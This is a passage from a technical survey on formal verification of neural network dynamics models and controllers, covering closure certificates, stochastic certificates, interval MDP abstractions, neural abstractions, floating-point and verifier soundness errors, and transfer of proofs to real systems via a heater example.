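Nadali and colleagues represent T as a ReLU network and do not need the model's formula. They sample the next state at the centre of each cell of a grid and train until the conditions hold at the samples with a margin η. If the conditions change by at most L per unit of distance and the cells have width e, a margin of at least Le/2 ensures that the conditions also hold at all states in between. The method would work for a learned model as well as for a simulator. They tested it on an oscillator with one variable, two heated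 rooms and a pendulum with a neural network controller. Training took about five hours for the oscillator and four for the rooms.

The tests are small, and the room example proves less than it seems to. Its state set covers temperatures from 9 to 19 degrees and its unsafe set runs from 21 to 23, so the safety half of the requirement is true whatever the rooms do. The liveness half, as worded, requires all states outside two marked regions to occur only finitely often, but the equations make the rooms settle at about 16 degrees, which is outside those regions. The requirement that makes sense is that the rooms pass through the marked region from 11 to 12 degrees only finitely often as they warm up. In all three tests, Nadali and colleagues estimated L, but a proof needs a guaranteed upper bound on it.

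Working with pairs of states also takes more computation. A grid of a thousand cells gives a million pairs, and the third condition involves three states. For polynomials of degree 4 in a system with four variables, using pairs increases the matrix in the sum-of-squares search from 225 entries to 2,025.

### Several simple functions instead of one

Work in 2026 tries to make this easier by replacing one complicated T with several simple functions. Oumer and colleagues propose vector closure certificates, in which the induction step bounds each function by a combination of all of them, so the functions only have to describe the reachable pairs jointly. To prove that F is visited only finitely often, it is enough that at least one function decreases between any two visits, by the Ramsey argument. If F consists of several separate regions, each can have its own function.

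They also define a vector version for functions of single states. Here all the functions must fall together at each visit, since one-step conditions do not allow them to take turns. In exchange, the number of variables does not double. Their results for three systems were:

| System and requirement | One closure certificate | Several functions of pairs | Functions of single states |
|---|---|---|---|
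| Van der Pol oscillator, 2 variables, safety | Degree 5, 1,263 s | 3 functions, degree 4, 119 s | 1 barrier certificate, degree 5, 69 s |
| Coupled oscillators, 3 variables, finitely many visits | None up to degree 4 | 2 functions, degree 3, 391 s | 2 functions, degree 3, 50 s |
| Predator and prey, 4 variables, visit two regions and settle in a third | None up to degree 4 | 3 functions, degree 3, 3,003 s | 2 functions, degree 5, 210 s |

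Functions of pairs of states needed lower degrees than a single closure certificate, but functions of single states were faster in all three cases. The main reason to use functions of pairs is therefore what they can prove in principle. The user must choose the matrix that combines the functions before each search, and Oumer and colleagues found suitable matrices by trial and error. These systems have explicit equations, and for the oscillators the search replaced every sine with x − x³/6, so that proof applies to the simplified system.

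An interpolation-inspired closure certificate uses a separate function for each time gap between states. T₀ covers pairs one step apart, T₁ covers pairs two steps apart, and so on up to T_k, which covers all pairs more than k steps apart. Only T_k has to decrease between visits, because infinitely many visits always include infinitely many that are more than k steps apart. For the heater with k = 1, T₁ only has to cover pairs in which the error has shrunk at least by the factor 0.64, so the required decrease is easier to achieve. Oumer and colleagues prove that whenever the corresponding sequence of barrier functions can establish safety, a sequence of this kind can too. They search for the functions with sums of squares or, if only samples are available, with a linear program and a Lipschitz bound.

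Neural proofs of such requirements have also worked for systems that are not learned. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant*, by Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, trains one certificate that contains both an invariant, for safety, and a ranking function, for liveness. A learner and a checker again take turns. The systems are digital hardware designs in SystemVerilog, whose states are finite bit strings and whose next state is determined exactly by the code. The reported speed-ups over standard model checkers therefore give little indication of how well the method would work on a neural dynamics model with continuous states.

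### Noise

With random noise, V cannot fall at every step, so the condition applies to its average. A ranking supermartingale is a function V ≥ 0 with

E[V(f̂(x) + v)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the goal.

The trajectory then reaches the goal with probability 1, and the average number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε. If the heater has Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and V = x², the average of V after one step is f̂(x)² + 0.01. Outside the goal, V therefore falls by at least 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 per step on average. From x = 2, the room reaches the goal in at most 50 steps on average.

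Under Gaussian noise, reaching the goal and staying there forever has probability 0, as does staying safe forever. But the condition holds at every state outside the goal, so the room returns to the goal infinitely often with probability 1. Its temperature has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.17 degrees, so it is outside the goal roughly 0.3% of the time.

A similar function gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) requires a function V with V ≥ 0 everywhere, V ≤ 1 on the starting states and V ≥ 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states. At every state outside the goal where V ≤ 1/(1 − p), V must also fall by at least ε on average in one step. If each trajectory stops when it reaches the goal or when V reaches 1/(1 −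 p), the average of V never rises above 1, so V can reach 1/(1 − p) on at most a fraction 1 − p of trajectories. The average fall of at least ε per step ensures that the others reach the goal, so the probability of reaching it safely is at least p.

For the heater, V = x²/4 is at most 1 on the starts and at least 2.25 on the unsafe states, which gives p = 0.56. Higher powers of x/2 separate the two sets more sharply, so the fourth power gives 0.80 and the tenth gives 0.98. Both still fall on average everywhere outside the goal. Unlike the stochastic barrier bound for N steps, these values of p do not get worse with time, because they cover only the steps before the system reaches the goal.

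## Finite abstractions, which reduce the model to a graph of regions

Barrier certificates and ranking functions become hard to find when a requirement has several parts, such as visiting two places in any order while avoiding a third. Model checkers, the programs that verify software and hardware, handle such requirements routinely, but they usually need a system with finitely many states, and a learned model has infinitely many. An engineer can still use a model checker by dividing the state space into finitely many regions, called cells, and drawing a graph of the moves the model can make between them. This graph is a finite abstraction of the model.

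### Cells and arrows

Building the graph takes three steps:

1. Cut the state space so that each cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside every region that the requirement mentions.
2. For each cell, enclose the set of next states, for example with the linear bounds that reachability tools use.
3. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that the enclosure touches.

Seven cells cover the heater's states from −2 to 2. A round bracket means the end point belongs to the neighbouring cell.

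| Cell | Next states | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1.5) | [−1.6, −1.2) | Itself and [−1.5, −1) |
| [−1.5, −1) | [−1.2, −0.8) | Itself and [−1, −0.5) |
| [−1, −0.5) | [−0.8, −0.4) | Itself and the goal |
| Goal [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.4, 0.4] | Itself |
| (0.5, 1] | (0.4, 0.8] | Itself and the goal |
| (1, 1.5] | (0.8, 1.05] | Itself and (0.5, 1] |
| (1.5, 2] | (1.05, 1.3] | (1, 1.5] |

Every step of the model corresponds to an arrow in the graph, so every trajectory follows a path through it. If all paths meet the requirement, all trajectories do too. In this graph no arrow leaves the seven cells, so the heater model never gets more than two degrees off. The proof holds for all time because the cells reachable from the starting cells form an invariant set.

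Some paths in the graph, however, match no trajectory. The graph allows a path to stay in (1, 1.5] for three steps, but a trajectory that did so would have to start above 2.2, outside that interval. Such a graph is therefore sound but not complete. Samari and colleagues also describe complete abstractions, for which a controller works on the graph if and only if it works on the original system.

### Why loops make liveness harder

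Extra arrows do no harm to a safety proof unless they lead to an unsafe cell, but a single extra arrow from a cell to itself can make a liveness proof fail. For example, the cell (0.5, 1] maps to (0.4, 0.8], which overlaps it, so the graph contains a path that stays in the cell forever and never reaches the goal. The model has no such trajectory, because each step shrinks the state by a fifth and the state leaves the cell within four steps.

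To remove the loop, the checker has to cut the cell into pieces that the model leaves in one step. A piece (a, b] has this property if 0.8b ≤ a, so b can be at most 1.25 times a. Starting from 0.5 and making each piece as wide as possible gives cuts at 0.5, 0.625, 0.78125 and 0.9765625, and each piece maps exactly onto the one below it. Rounding the last two cuts to 0.781 and 0.977 brings a loop back, because 0.8 × 0.977 = 0.7816, which is still inside the piece.

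Continuing outwards in the same way gives five cells on the warm side and seven on the cold side, or 13 with the goal. The longest path to the goal has seven arrows, which matches the model's true deadline of seven steps. The number of arrows from a cell to the goal is a ranking function, so the graph search finds one automatically. Cells of equal width could be at most 0.125 wide, so the partition would need 25 of them.

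Alternatively, the checker can keep the loop and use the ranking function |x| to show that no trajectory follows it forever.

Some true liveness properties cannot be proved by building a finite graph with no loop outside the goal. If such a graph has n cells, every trajectory must reach the goal within n steps. Under the map x ↦ 2x, every start in 0 < x ≤ 1 reaches the goal x > 0.9, but starts closer to 0 take longer, and no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. So for any finite number of cells, some trajectory visits the same cell twice before it reaches the goal, and the graph has a loop.

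### Noisy models

With random noise, a state can move to many cells, and each arrow needs a probability. This probability depends on where in the cell the state is, so each arrow has a lower and an upper bound. The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), which consists of finite sets of cells and controller actions, and a probability interval for every combination of cell, action and next cell.

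Suppose the heater has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. From the cell (0.5, 0.625], the model predicts a next state between 0.4 and 0.5, and noise then moves the state away from the prediction:

| Next cell | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| (0.5, 0.625] | 0.146 | 0.394 |
| (0.625, 0.781] | 0.012 | 0.103 |
| Anything warmer | 0.000 | 0.002 |

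The checker then models the actual probabilities as chosen at every step by an adversary, who can pick any values within the intervals that add up to 1. It calculates a lower limit on the true probability that the requirement holds by assuming the adversary tries to make the requirement fail, and an upper limit by assuming the adversary tries to make it hold.

The cells must be small for the lower limit to be useful. With (0.5, 1] as one cell, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within ten steps is only 1.3%. From x = 1 the predicted next state is 0.8, which is three standard deviations outside the goal, so the chance of arriving in one step is about 0.1%. The opponent can choose this probability at every step, as if the room always returned to x = 1. With the four cuts from the noise-free case, the guarantee rises to 98.6% for starts in (0.5, 0.625], 96.0% for the next cell and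 90.5% for the one after. The true probability is above 99% for all three.

The coarse cell works well when there is no deadline. A chance of at least 0.1% at every step becomes near certainty if the room has unlimited time, so the lower bound only has to be above zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how this can fail when the intervals come from sampled data. If linear dynamics determine which moves exist, enough samples make every probability either exactly zero or clearly above zero. But a method based on a Lipschitz bound can enlarge the enclosures enough to include moves nobody observed. The intervals for these moves have a lower bound of zero, so the opponent can block them forever.

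### From a neural model to a controller

In 2022, existing methods for neural dynamics models handled only simple safety requirements and often ignored noise. Adams and colleagues used an IMDP to design controllers for more complex tasks, written in LTLf. Their system has a finite set of actions, each modeled by its own network. Actions can stand for different feedback controllers, in which case each network describes the system under one controller, and the problem is to decide when to switch between them.

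1. They change coordinates so that the noise is independent in each direction and has variance 1, then cut the safe set into boxes. The probability of landing in a box is now a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities. Everything outside the safe set becomes a single cell that the system cannot leave.
2. They bound each network on each box between two linear functions. Evaluating these functions at the corners of the box is enough to enclose all predicted next states.
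3. For each target box, the probability of landing there is highest when the prediction is as close as possible to the box's centre, and lowest when it is as far away as possible. In the heater table, for example, the goal's centre is 0, so a prediction of 0.4 gives the highest probability and 0.5 the lowest. Each bound therefore takes one evaluation of a formula instead of an optimisation.
4. An existing algorithm finds the strategy with the best worst-case probability of completing the task. To run the controller, a program looks up which box the state is in and takes the action that the strategy gives.

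They prove that the neural model's probability of success under this controller lies in the range computed for the IMDP.

If the range is too wide, the program refines the grid. It scores each box by multiplying the width of the box's success range by the total width of the probability intervals on arrows that lead into the box. It then splits the boxes with the highest scores, each along the direction in which the network's linear bounds stretch it most, and repeats the calculation. Refinement can remove spurious arrows but not real ones. In the heater network with the spike, the cell that contains 1.505 has an arrow to the unsafe states however small the cell is.

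| Task | State variables | Actions | Hidden layers × units | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two regions, avoid obstacles | 2 | 4 | 3 × 20 | 1,500 | 65 s |
| Car overtakes an obstacle | 3 | 7 | 4 × 50 | About 10,000 | 36 min |
| Reach a region, avoid obstacles | 5 | 3 | 5 × 100 | About 15,000 | 2 h |

Adams and colleagues sorted the starting boxes into those where the controller guarantees success with probability at least 0.95, those where it cannot achieve that probability, and those left undecided. For the car, refinement concentrated on critical places such as the corners of the obstacle, and the final grid had about a fifth of the cells of an equally fine uniform grid. In the five-variable task, the method reached a definite answer for a large part of the starting region, although 15,000 cells amount to fewer than seven divisions per variable.

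Noise probably helped. In the two-variable task its standard deviation was 0.45, while 1,500 equal cells would be only about 0.1 wide. The master's thesis *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions* (ten Voorde, 2024) applied the same framework to a learned cart and pendulum with much less noise. With 25,600 cells, each was 27 to 69 times as wide as the noise's standard deviation, depending on the variable. For a single controller, the method certified no cells at the 0.95 level in the slice that ten Voorde examined, although simulations from many of these cells almost always succeeded. The heater example shows why small noise is a problem when cells are wide. With a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a prediction of 0.8 would be 30 standard deviations outside the goal, and the lower bound on the probability of arrival would be practically zero.

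In a second test, the strategy could switch between three controllers. Building the graph took 77 minutes. The strategy switched erratically, and most simulated runs failed. One likely reason is that the algorithm has no basis for choosing between actions when the guaranteed probability is zero for all of them.

### The cost of more variables

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, tested abstractions on a building in which each room's temperature is one variable. They divided each temperature range into 12 parts and added one cell for everything outside:

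| Rooms | Cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 145 |
| 3 | 1,729 |
| 4 | 20,737 |
| 5 (calculated) | 248,833 |
| 10 (calculated) | About 62 billion |

The number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of cells, so four rooms have 430 million possible arrows. If the controller has a continuous range of inputs, the engineer has to divide that range too, and Samari and colleagues point out that the computation also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

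One way to keep the grid small is to replace the model with one that has fewer variables, bound the difference between the two, and grid the smaller model. For noisy systems, the bound holds only with a certain probability. Abate regards scalability as the main difficulty with abstractions and recommends them only where appropriate.

### Tighter graphs from the same cells

Keeping more information about the transition probabilities can improve the guarantees without adding cells. Gracia and Lahijanian found that IMDPs lose information because they bound the probability of each next cell separately. In their example, six cells lie in a row and the noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges. The first range takes the state to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, to cell 5 or 6.

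No range guarantees that the state lands in a particular cell, so every lower bound in the IMDP is zero. The upper bounds are 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the others. These intervals let the opponent avoid cells 5 and 6 altogether, so the guaranteed probability of landing in either cell is zero, even though the fifth range always puts the state in one of them.

Gracia and Lahijanian instead use a set-valued Markov decision process, in which each noise range has probability 1/5 and leads to a particular pair of cells. The opponent only chooses which cell of the pair the state enters, so the guarantee is 1/5. They prove that for the same cells and noise ranges, this kind of graph never gives looser bounds than an IMDP. The calculation is also simple, because the checker just takes the lowest success probability among the cells each noise range leads to and then averages over the ranges.

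The improvement was largest where the IMDP was weakest. The figures below are averages over 100 randomly chosen starting cells:

| System | Cells | Noise ranges | Guarantee, IMDP | Guarantee, set-valued | Success in simulation, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 0.645 | 0.923 | 0.999 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.048 | 0.411 | 0.913 |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.479 | 0.707 | 0.909 |
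| Four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.857 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

For the three-variable unicycle with 101 noise ranges, finding the controller took 24 minutes with the set-valued method and 7 with the IMDP. On the finest grid for the two-variable unicycle, the set-valued method took 4.5 minutes and the IMDP took 17. These systems have known equations, but the set-valued method only needs an enclosure of the next states for each cell and noise range, which linear bounds can also provide for a neural model.

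### Networks as abstractions of known systems

So far the network has been the complicated object and the graph the simple one. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, reverse the roles. They start with known but awkward equations, dx/dt = f(x), and train a small network N to stand in for them. A checker then proves that the gap between f(x) and N(x) is at most ε everywhere in a region of interest. The abstraction is the system

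dx/dt = N(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where the disturbance d can take any value within its limit at any moment. Every trajectory of the known system that stays in the region is also a trajectory of this one, because the difference between f(x) and N(x) is itself an allowed disturbance. If the abstraction is safe, the known system is safe too.

Suppose a room's known equation resembles the continuous heater but has a smooth bend at x = 1 instead of a corner:

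dx/dt = −0.2x − 0.15·(x − 1 + √((x − 1)² + 0.01)).

The heater's one-unit network differs from this by at most 0.015, with the largest gap at x = 1. At x = 2 the abstract room cools at a rate of at least 0.685, and at x = −2 it warms at a rate of at least 0.385, so it stays between the two. Outside the goal, it moves inwards at a rate of at least 0.085, so it also reaches the goal. The abstraction cannot show that the room settles closer to the set temperature than x = 0.075, because the network's cooling rate there is exactly 0.015 and a constant disturbance of that size can hold the abstract room there forever.

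Abate and colleagues find the network with the same kind of learner-and-checker loop that finds barrier certificates, with the SMT solver looking for a state where the error exceeds the limit. Each combination of on and off units corresponds to a region with its own linear equation, so training the network also determines how the state space is divided. The regions can have any flat-sided shape, and there are often few of them. The network for a jet engine model had 26 units, which allow 67 million combinations, but only eight regions. SpaceEx, an existing tool for piecewise linear systems, then computes the reachable states up to a fixed time.

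Flow*, a tool that works on the original equations, was about 165 times as fast as the neural abstraction method on the jet engine and 3.5 times as fast on a steam governor. On the other four systems, only the neural abstraction gave a proof. Flow* relies on derivatives, and two of these systems have derivatives that become infinite at some states. The neural abstraction method still works only for systems with few variables, because the SMT solver slows down sharply as formulas grow and SpaceEx performs poorly with many regions.

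The best kind of network depends on the system. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares ReLU networks with networks that use step functions or smooth sigmoid units. Step functions give a constant rate of change in each region, which is easy to analyse but less precise. For the heater between 0.5 and 1, a constant rate of −0.15 with an error of 0.05 is enough to prove that the room keeps cooling. Sigmoid networks can follow curved equations more closely, but they need a checker for nonlinear systems.

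Edwards and colleagues also apply the idea to complex neural ODEs. They replace the large learned network with a smaller one that has a certified error, and the checker computes reachable sets for the smaller network.

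## Errors in the checking itself

A sound method never proves a false statement, but engineers rely on a program that implements it. That program rounds numbers, may contain bugs, and reads the network and the requirement from files that may not match the deployed system. A false proof is harder to spot than a false counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on the reported input, while a tool that reports "verified" usually supplies nothing to check.

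### Rounding

Most proofs treat weights and states as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps about seven significant digits. For the heater, rounding changes each step by less than a millionth of a degree, and since L = 0.8, the total error stays below five millionths. This is harmless because the model meets its STL requirement with a margin of at least 0.081 degrees.

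Rounding matters when a network adds numbers of very different sizes. Suppose training had produced the heater in this form:

f̂(x) = x − 0.2·(max(0, x + 10⁸) − 10⁸) − 0.3·max(0, x − 1).

Over the real numbers, the large constant cancels, and this formula exactly matches the heater network on all relevant states. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ for every x from −2 to 2, and the term that should cool or warm the room is always 0. A room that starts at −2 stays there, and one that starts at 2 goes through 1.7, 1.49 and 1.343 and settles one degree too warm. A proof over the real numbers that the model reaches its goal is therefore correct but does not apply to the single-precision program. In double precision, the term is no longer rounded away.

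*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that an attacker can systematically exploit floating-point errors in verifiers. The first method takes an ordinary pretrained network that a complete verifier has certified as robust to small input changes, and efficiently searches for a counterexample. The second constructs a network whose architecture and weights make an incomplete verifier return wrong results. The first is more worrying for engineers because it works on networks that nobody designed to deceive the verifier.

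The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For the network above, with starting states from −2 to 2, x + 10⁸ then lies between 10⁸ − 8 and 10⁸ + 8, and the next state lies between −3.9 and 3.6. These bounds are sound but too wide to be useful. They also hold for the running program, because interval arithmetic repeats the network's operations in the same order. A verifier that uses linear bounds in double precision would cancel the constant and find the slope 0.8, so its proof would apply only to the real-number formula.

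Outward rounding can make a proof fail when the bounds leave no slack. In the heater's 13-cell graph, the cell (0.5, 0.625] maps exactly onto (0.4, 0.5], which lies inside the goal. Rounding the upper limit up moves it just past 0.5, so the program draws an arrow from the cell to itself and the liveness proof fails. Slightly narrower cells restore the proof, and 13 are still enough.

Verifiers differ in how they handle rounding errors. PyRAT, which is based on zonotopes, is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, according to its developers. The fastest verifiers get their speed from GPUs. α,β-CROWN lets the user choose between single and double precision. Double precision makes rounding errors much smaller but does not bound them.

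### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Bugs are harder to rule out than rounding errors. Developers used to test verifiers mainly by comparing their results, which does not help when one tool reports a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no competing tool could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

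Zhou and colleagues therefore trained 26 small classifiers with counterexamples planted in them, much like the spike in the heater network. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify a chosen input near the edge of the permitted range, and the other makes it resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 counterexamples missed by strong attacks, including a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They also added instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers could not assume every "verified" result was wrong.

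Three verifiers reported proofs of false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs when they split on whether units were on or off, all on networks with average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean and then moves the block by a set distance called the stride. Both tools compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which had a bug, since fixed, that treated the stride as equal to the block's width. Tools that share code can therefore give the same wrong answer. CROWN-Reach, one of the four tools in ARCH-COMP, also builds on auto_LiRPA. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on networks with tanh units and on vision transformers, for reasons that remain unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, though neither supported the transformers.

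### Disputed results in competitions

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for verifying single networks, as opposed to closed loops. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a scoring system that gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers:

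| Tool | Wrong answers | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on image classifiers under distribution shift |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic puzzles |
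| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures count invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's total comes at least partly from a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's error was on a benchmark that its own team proposed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) openly states that every SoundnessBench instance that year had a counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. In 2026, several tools each proved 14 of the 60 instances.

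The logic-puzzle networks have known answers by construction. Each network encodes a formula, and its only counterexamples are the inputs of zeros and ones that satisfy the formula. These counterexamples are isolated points, so there is no tolerance for rounding error.

A tool without recorded errors may still be unsound. SobolBox estimates a network's output range from samples, and its developer calls its proofs "high-confidence but unsound". On 21 image-generation instances, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight properties and refuted twelve. SobolBox received credit for proving nine, because no tool found a counterexample to the extra one. Vibecheck came second overall with no recorded errors, although its developers had the AI coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months.

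Numerical tolerances can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Take the true claim that heater starts from 1 to 2 lead to a next state of at most 1.3. If the rules let an input exceed its limit by 0.0001, then 2.0001 is an acceptable start, and its next state of 1.30005 counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed such tolerances. Since 2026 the input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output in a fixed software environment. If that output falls short of violating the claim by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but its result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computation is itself rounded, so the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but does not guarantee that they are correct.

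### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also write down its proof for a separate program to check. Suppose it claims that starts from 1 to 2 lead to a heater state of at most 0.95 after two steps. After one step, x₁ is at most 1.3. The log then contains two cases:

- If x₁ ≤ 1, the unit is off. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 0.8 gives x₂ ≤ 0.8.
- If x₁ ≥ 1, the unit is on. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1.3 by 0.5 and adding 0.3 gives x₂ ≤ 0.95.

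The checker confirms that the two cases cover every x₁ and redoes the multiplications with exact fractions. It does not have to search for the split or the multipliers, which takes most of the computation, so its code can be short enough for a person to review.

Proofs get longer as the number of cases grows, since each case needs its own entry. Calculating with exact fractions is also slower than the rounded arithmetic that makes graphics processors fast. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

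A log does not help if the checker and the verifier make the same error in interpreting the network. If both wrongly set the pooling stride to the block's width, the checker accepts the false proof. The developers of a formalised checker prove in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the checker accepts only valid logs. This proof requires an exact mathematical definition of every layer, which ONNX, the usual file format for networks, lacks. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that ONNX's documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, with no formula. VNN-LIB, the competition's language for requirements, had no formal syntax until version 2.0 introduced one in 2026.

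### Checking a different loop

Programs usually convert a network's output before using it. If an engineer leaves this conversion out of the check, even a perfect verifier will analyze a different closed loop from the one that will run. In ARCH-COMP's TORA benchmark, for example, the command to the arm is the network's output minus 10 for one controller and 11 times the output for two others.

Timing errors are easier to overlook. The controllers in ARCH-COMP hold each command between measurements, but immrax supports only controllers that act continuously, so it analyses a continuous version of every benchmark it attempts. This can hide unsafe behaviour. For example, a controller might set the rate of temperature change in a perfectly insulated room to u = −2.5x, where x is the number of degrees above the set temperature. With continuous control, a room that starts two degrees too warm cools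 smoothly to the set temperature. If the controller measures once per time unit, it holds the command −5 for the whole unit, and the room ends up three degrees too cold, which is unsafe. Each measured x is −1.5 times the previous one, so the swings keep growing.

In the single-pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation under continuous control, but the other three tools proved the requirement for the benchmark as written. Of the four proofs for cruise control, immrax's applies only to the continuous version.

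Extending a continuous-control proof to a sampled controller requires a bound on how far the held command can differ from the one the controller would give for the current state. If the state's speed is at most M, the state moves at most M·h during a sampling period h, so the held command of a controller with Lipschitz constant K is off by at most K·M·h. If the proof still holds with a command error of that size, it covers the sampled loop.

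### Discrete steps and the time between them

Sasaki and colleagues also define discrete-time versions of their continuous benchmarks using forward Euler steps, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))·Δt, which hold the rate at the start of each step constant throughout the step. The heater network is an Euler version of the continuous heater with a step of one time unit. From x = 2, the network reaches the goal at step 5, but the room in the continuous model is still 0.607 degrees too warm then and needs 5.97 units to get there. The proof that all starts from 1 to 2 reach the goal by step 5 therefore holds for the network but not for the continuous heater.

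Euler steps can also create violations. In the TORA equations without the arm, a cart on a frictionless spring swings with constant amplitude. Euler steps of 0.05 seconds make that amplitude grow by 65% in 20 seconds.

Replacing Euler steps with exact ones removes this error, but a discrete-time proof still covers only the sampled moments. Suppose a cart swings 2.5 metres to either side and passes the centre once per second. A check that samples its position only at those moments always reads 0, so it misses that the cart exceeds a 2-metre limit. The heater cannot have this problem, because a single temperature under a constant command moves in only one direction between samples.

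To check safety between samples, an engineer needs an upper bound M on the state's speed. If the sampling period is h, the state is always within h/2 of the nearest sample in time, so it is within M·h/2 of a sampled state. If every sample is at least that far inside the safe set, the whole trajectory is safe. M must bound the speed everywhere the state could go between samples, not only at the samples. For the swinging cart, M is about 7.9 metres per second, so the required margin is nearly 4 metres when sampling every second and about 0.4 metres when sampling every 0.1 seconds.

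When the model gives a rate of change, a Taylor model encloses the state throughout each step, so no separate bound M on the state's speed is needed. A one-step network predicts only the next sample and was trained only on samples, so M has to come from physics or faster recordings.

Proofs of arrival carry over to continuous time more easily, because the system only has to be in the goal at one sampled time. In the unicycle benchmark, simulated trajectories reach the target only at the last moment, and JuliaReach proves arrival by evaluating the reachable set at exactly ten seconds. Proving that the system stays in the goal still requires the speed limit.

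## Model error and what a proof about the model says about the real system

Even if the checker has no bugs and analyses exactly the loop that will run, its proof applies only to the learned model f̂. For example, the heater model reaches its goal from every start, but the sunny room never reaches it. Extending a proof to the real room requires a further argument with premises about the room itself.

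### The transfer argument

Let f be the real system's map, which nobody knows exactly. A property of the model also holds for the real system if three premises are true:

- Margin: the model has the property even if an error of up to ε changes every prediction.
- Accuracy: on a stated region D, the model's prediction is never more than ε away from the real next state.
- Containment: the real trajectories stay in D.

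Inside D, the real next state is f̂(x) + d, where d is the model's error at that state and |d| ≤ ε. Every real trajectory that stays in D is therefore one of the disturbed trajectories that the margin covers. The error can depend on the state in any way, as long as it stays within the limit. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) treats the error of a neural approximation as a bounded disturbance, as Abate and colleagues did for neural abstractions. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) similarly describes adding a conservative error bound to a learned network before computing reachable sets. For the heater, the error bound widens each enclosure by ε on both sides at every step.

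The containment premise looks circular. Suppose an engineer knows the error bound only for temperatures less than three degrees off, so D is the safe set. Proving that the room stays in D requires the error bound, which applies only while the room is in D.

Induction avoids the circularity. The proof needs a set W inside D that contains every starting state, with f̂(x) + d in W for every x in W and every |d| ≤ ε. The room starts in W. If it is in W at step k, it is also in D, so the error bound applies to that step and the next state is in W. The proof uses the bound only at the current state, which is already known to be in D. In continuous time, it is enough that the boundary of W also lies in D and that the model's rate of change there points inwards by more than ε.

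### How much error the heater tolerates

Each step of the heater model shrinks the temperature error by at least a fifth, so if the model's one-step prediction is off by at most ε, the real room satisfies |xₖ₊₁| ≤ 0.8|xₖ| + ε. The set |x| ≤ r maps into itself if 0.8r + ε ≤ r, that is, if r ≥ 5ε. A safety proof also requires r to be at least 2, to include the initial states, and less than 3, to exclude the unsafe states. Such an r exists for every ε below 0.6.

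An error bound of 0.6 is the largest that guarantees the room stays safe. With a constant error of −0.6, a room that starts two degrees too cold approaches three degrees too cold without reaching it. With −0.65, it becomes unsafe at step 8. In the model, a room that is too warm cools faster than a cold one warms, so on the warm side it tolerates errors up to 1.2.

A certificate may allow less model error than the safety property does. The barrier certificate x² − 4 is valid only for model errors up to 0.4, the same limit as for bounded noise. An engineer with an error bound of 0.5 therefore needs a larger invariant set, such as the one for x² − 6.25.

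Reaching the goal requires a much more accurate model. After k steps, the temperature error is at most 5ε + (2 − 5ε)·0.8ᵏ, which eventually falls below 0.5 only if ε is less than 0.1. With a constant model error of 0.1, the room approaches half a degree too warm and never reaches the goal. If ε is less than 0.1, the room also stays in the goal once it arrives.
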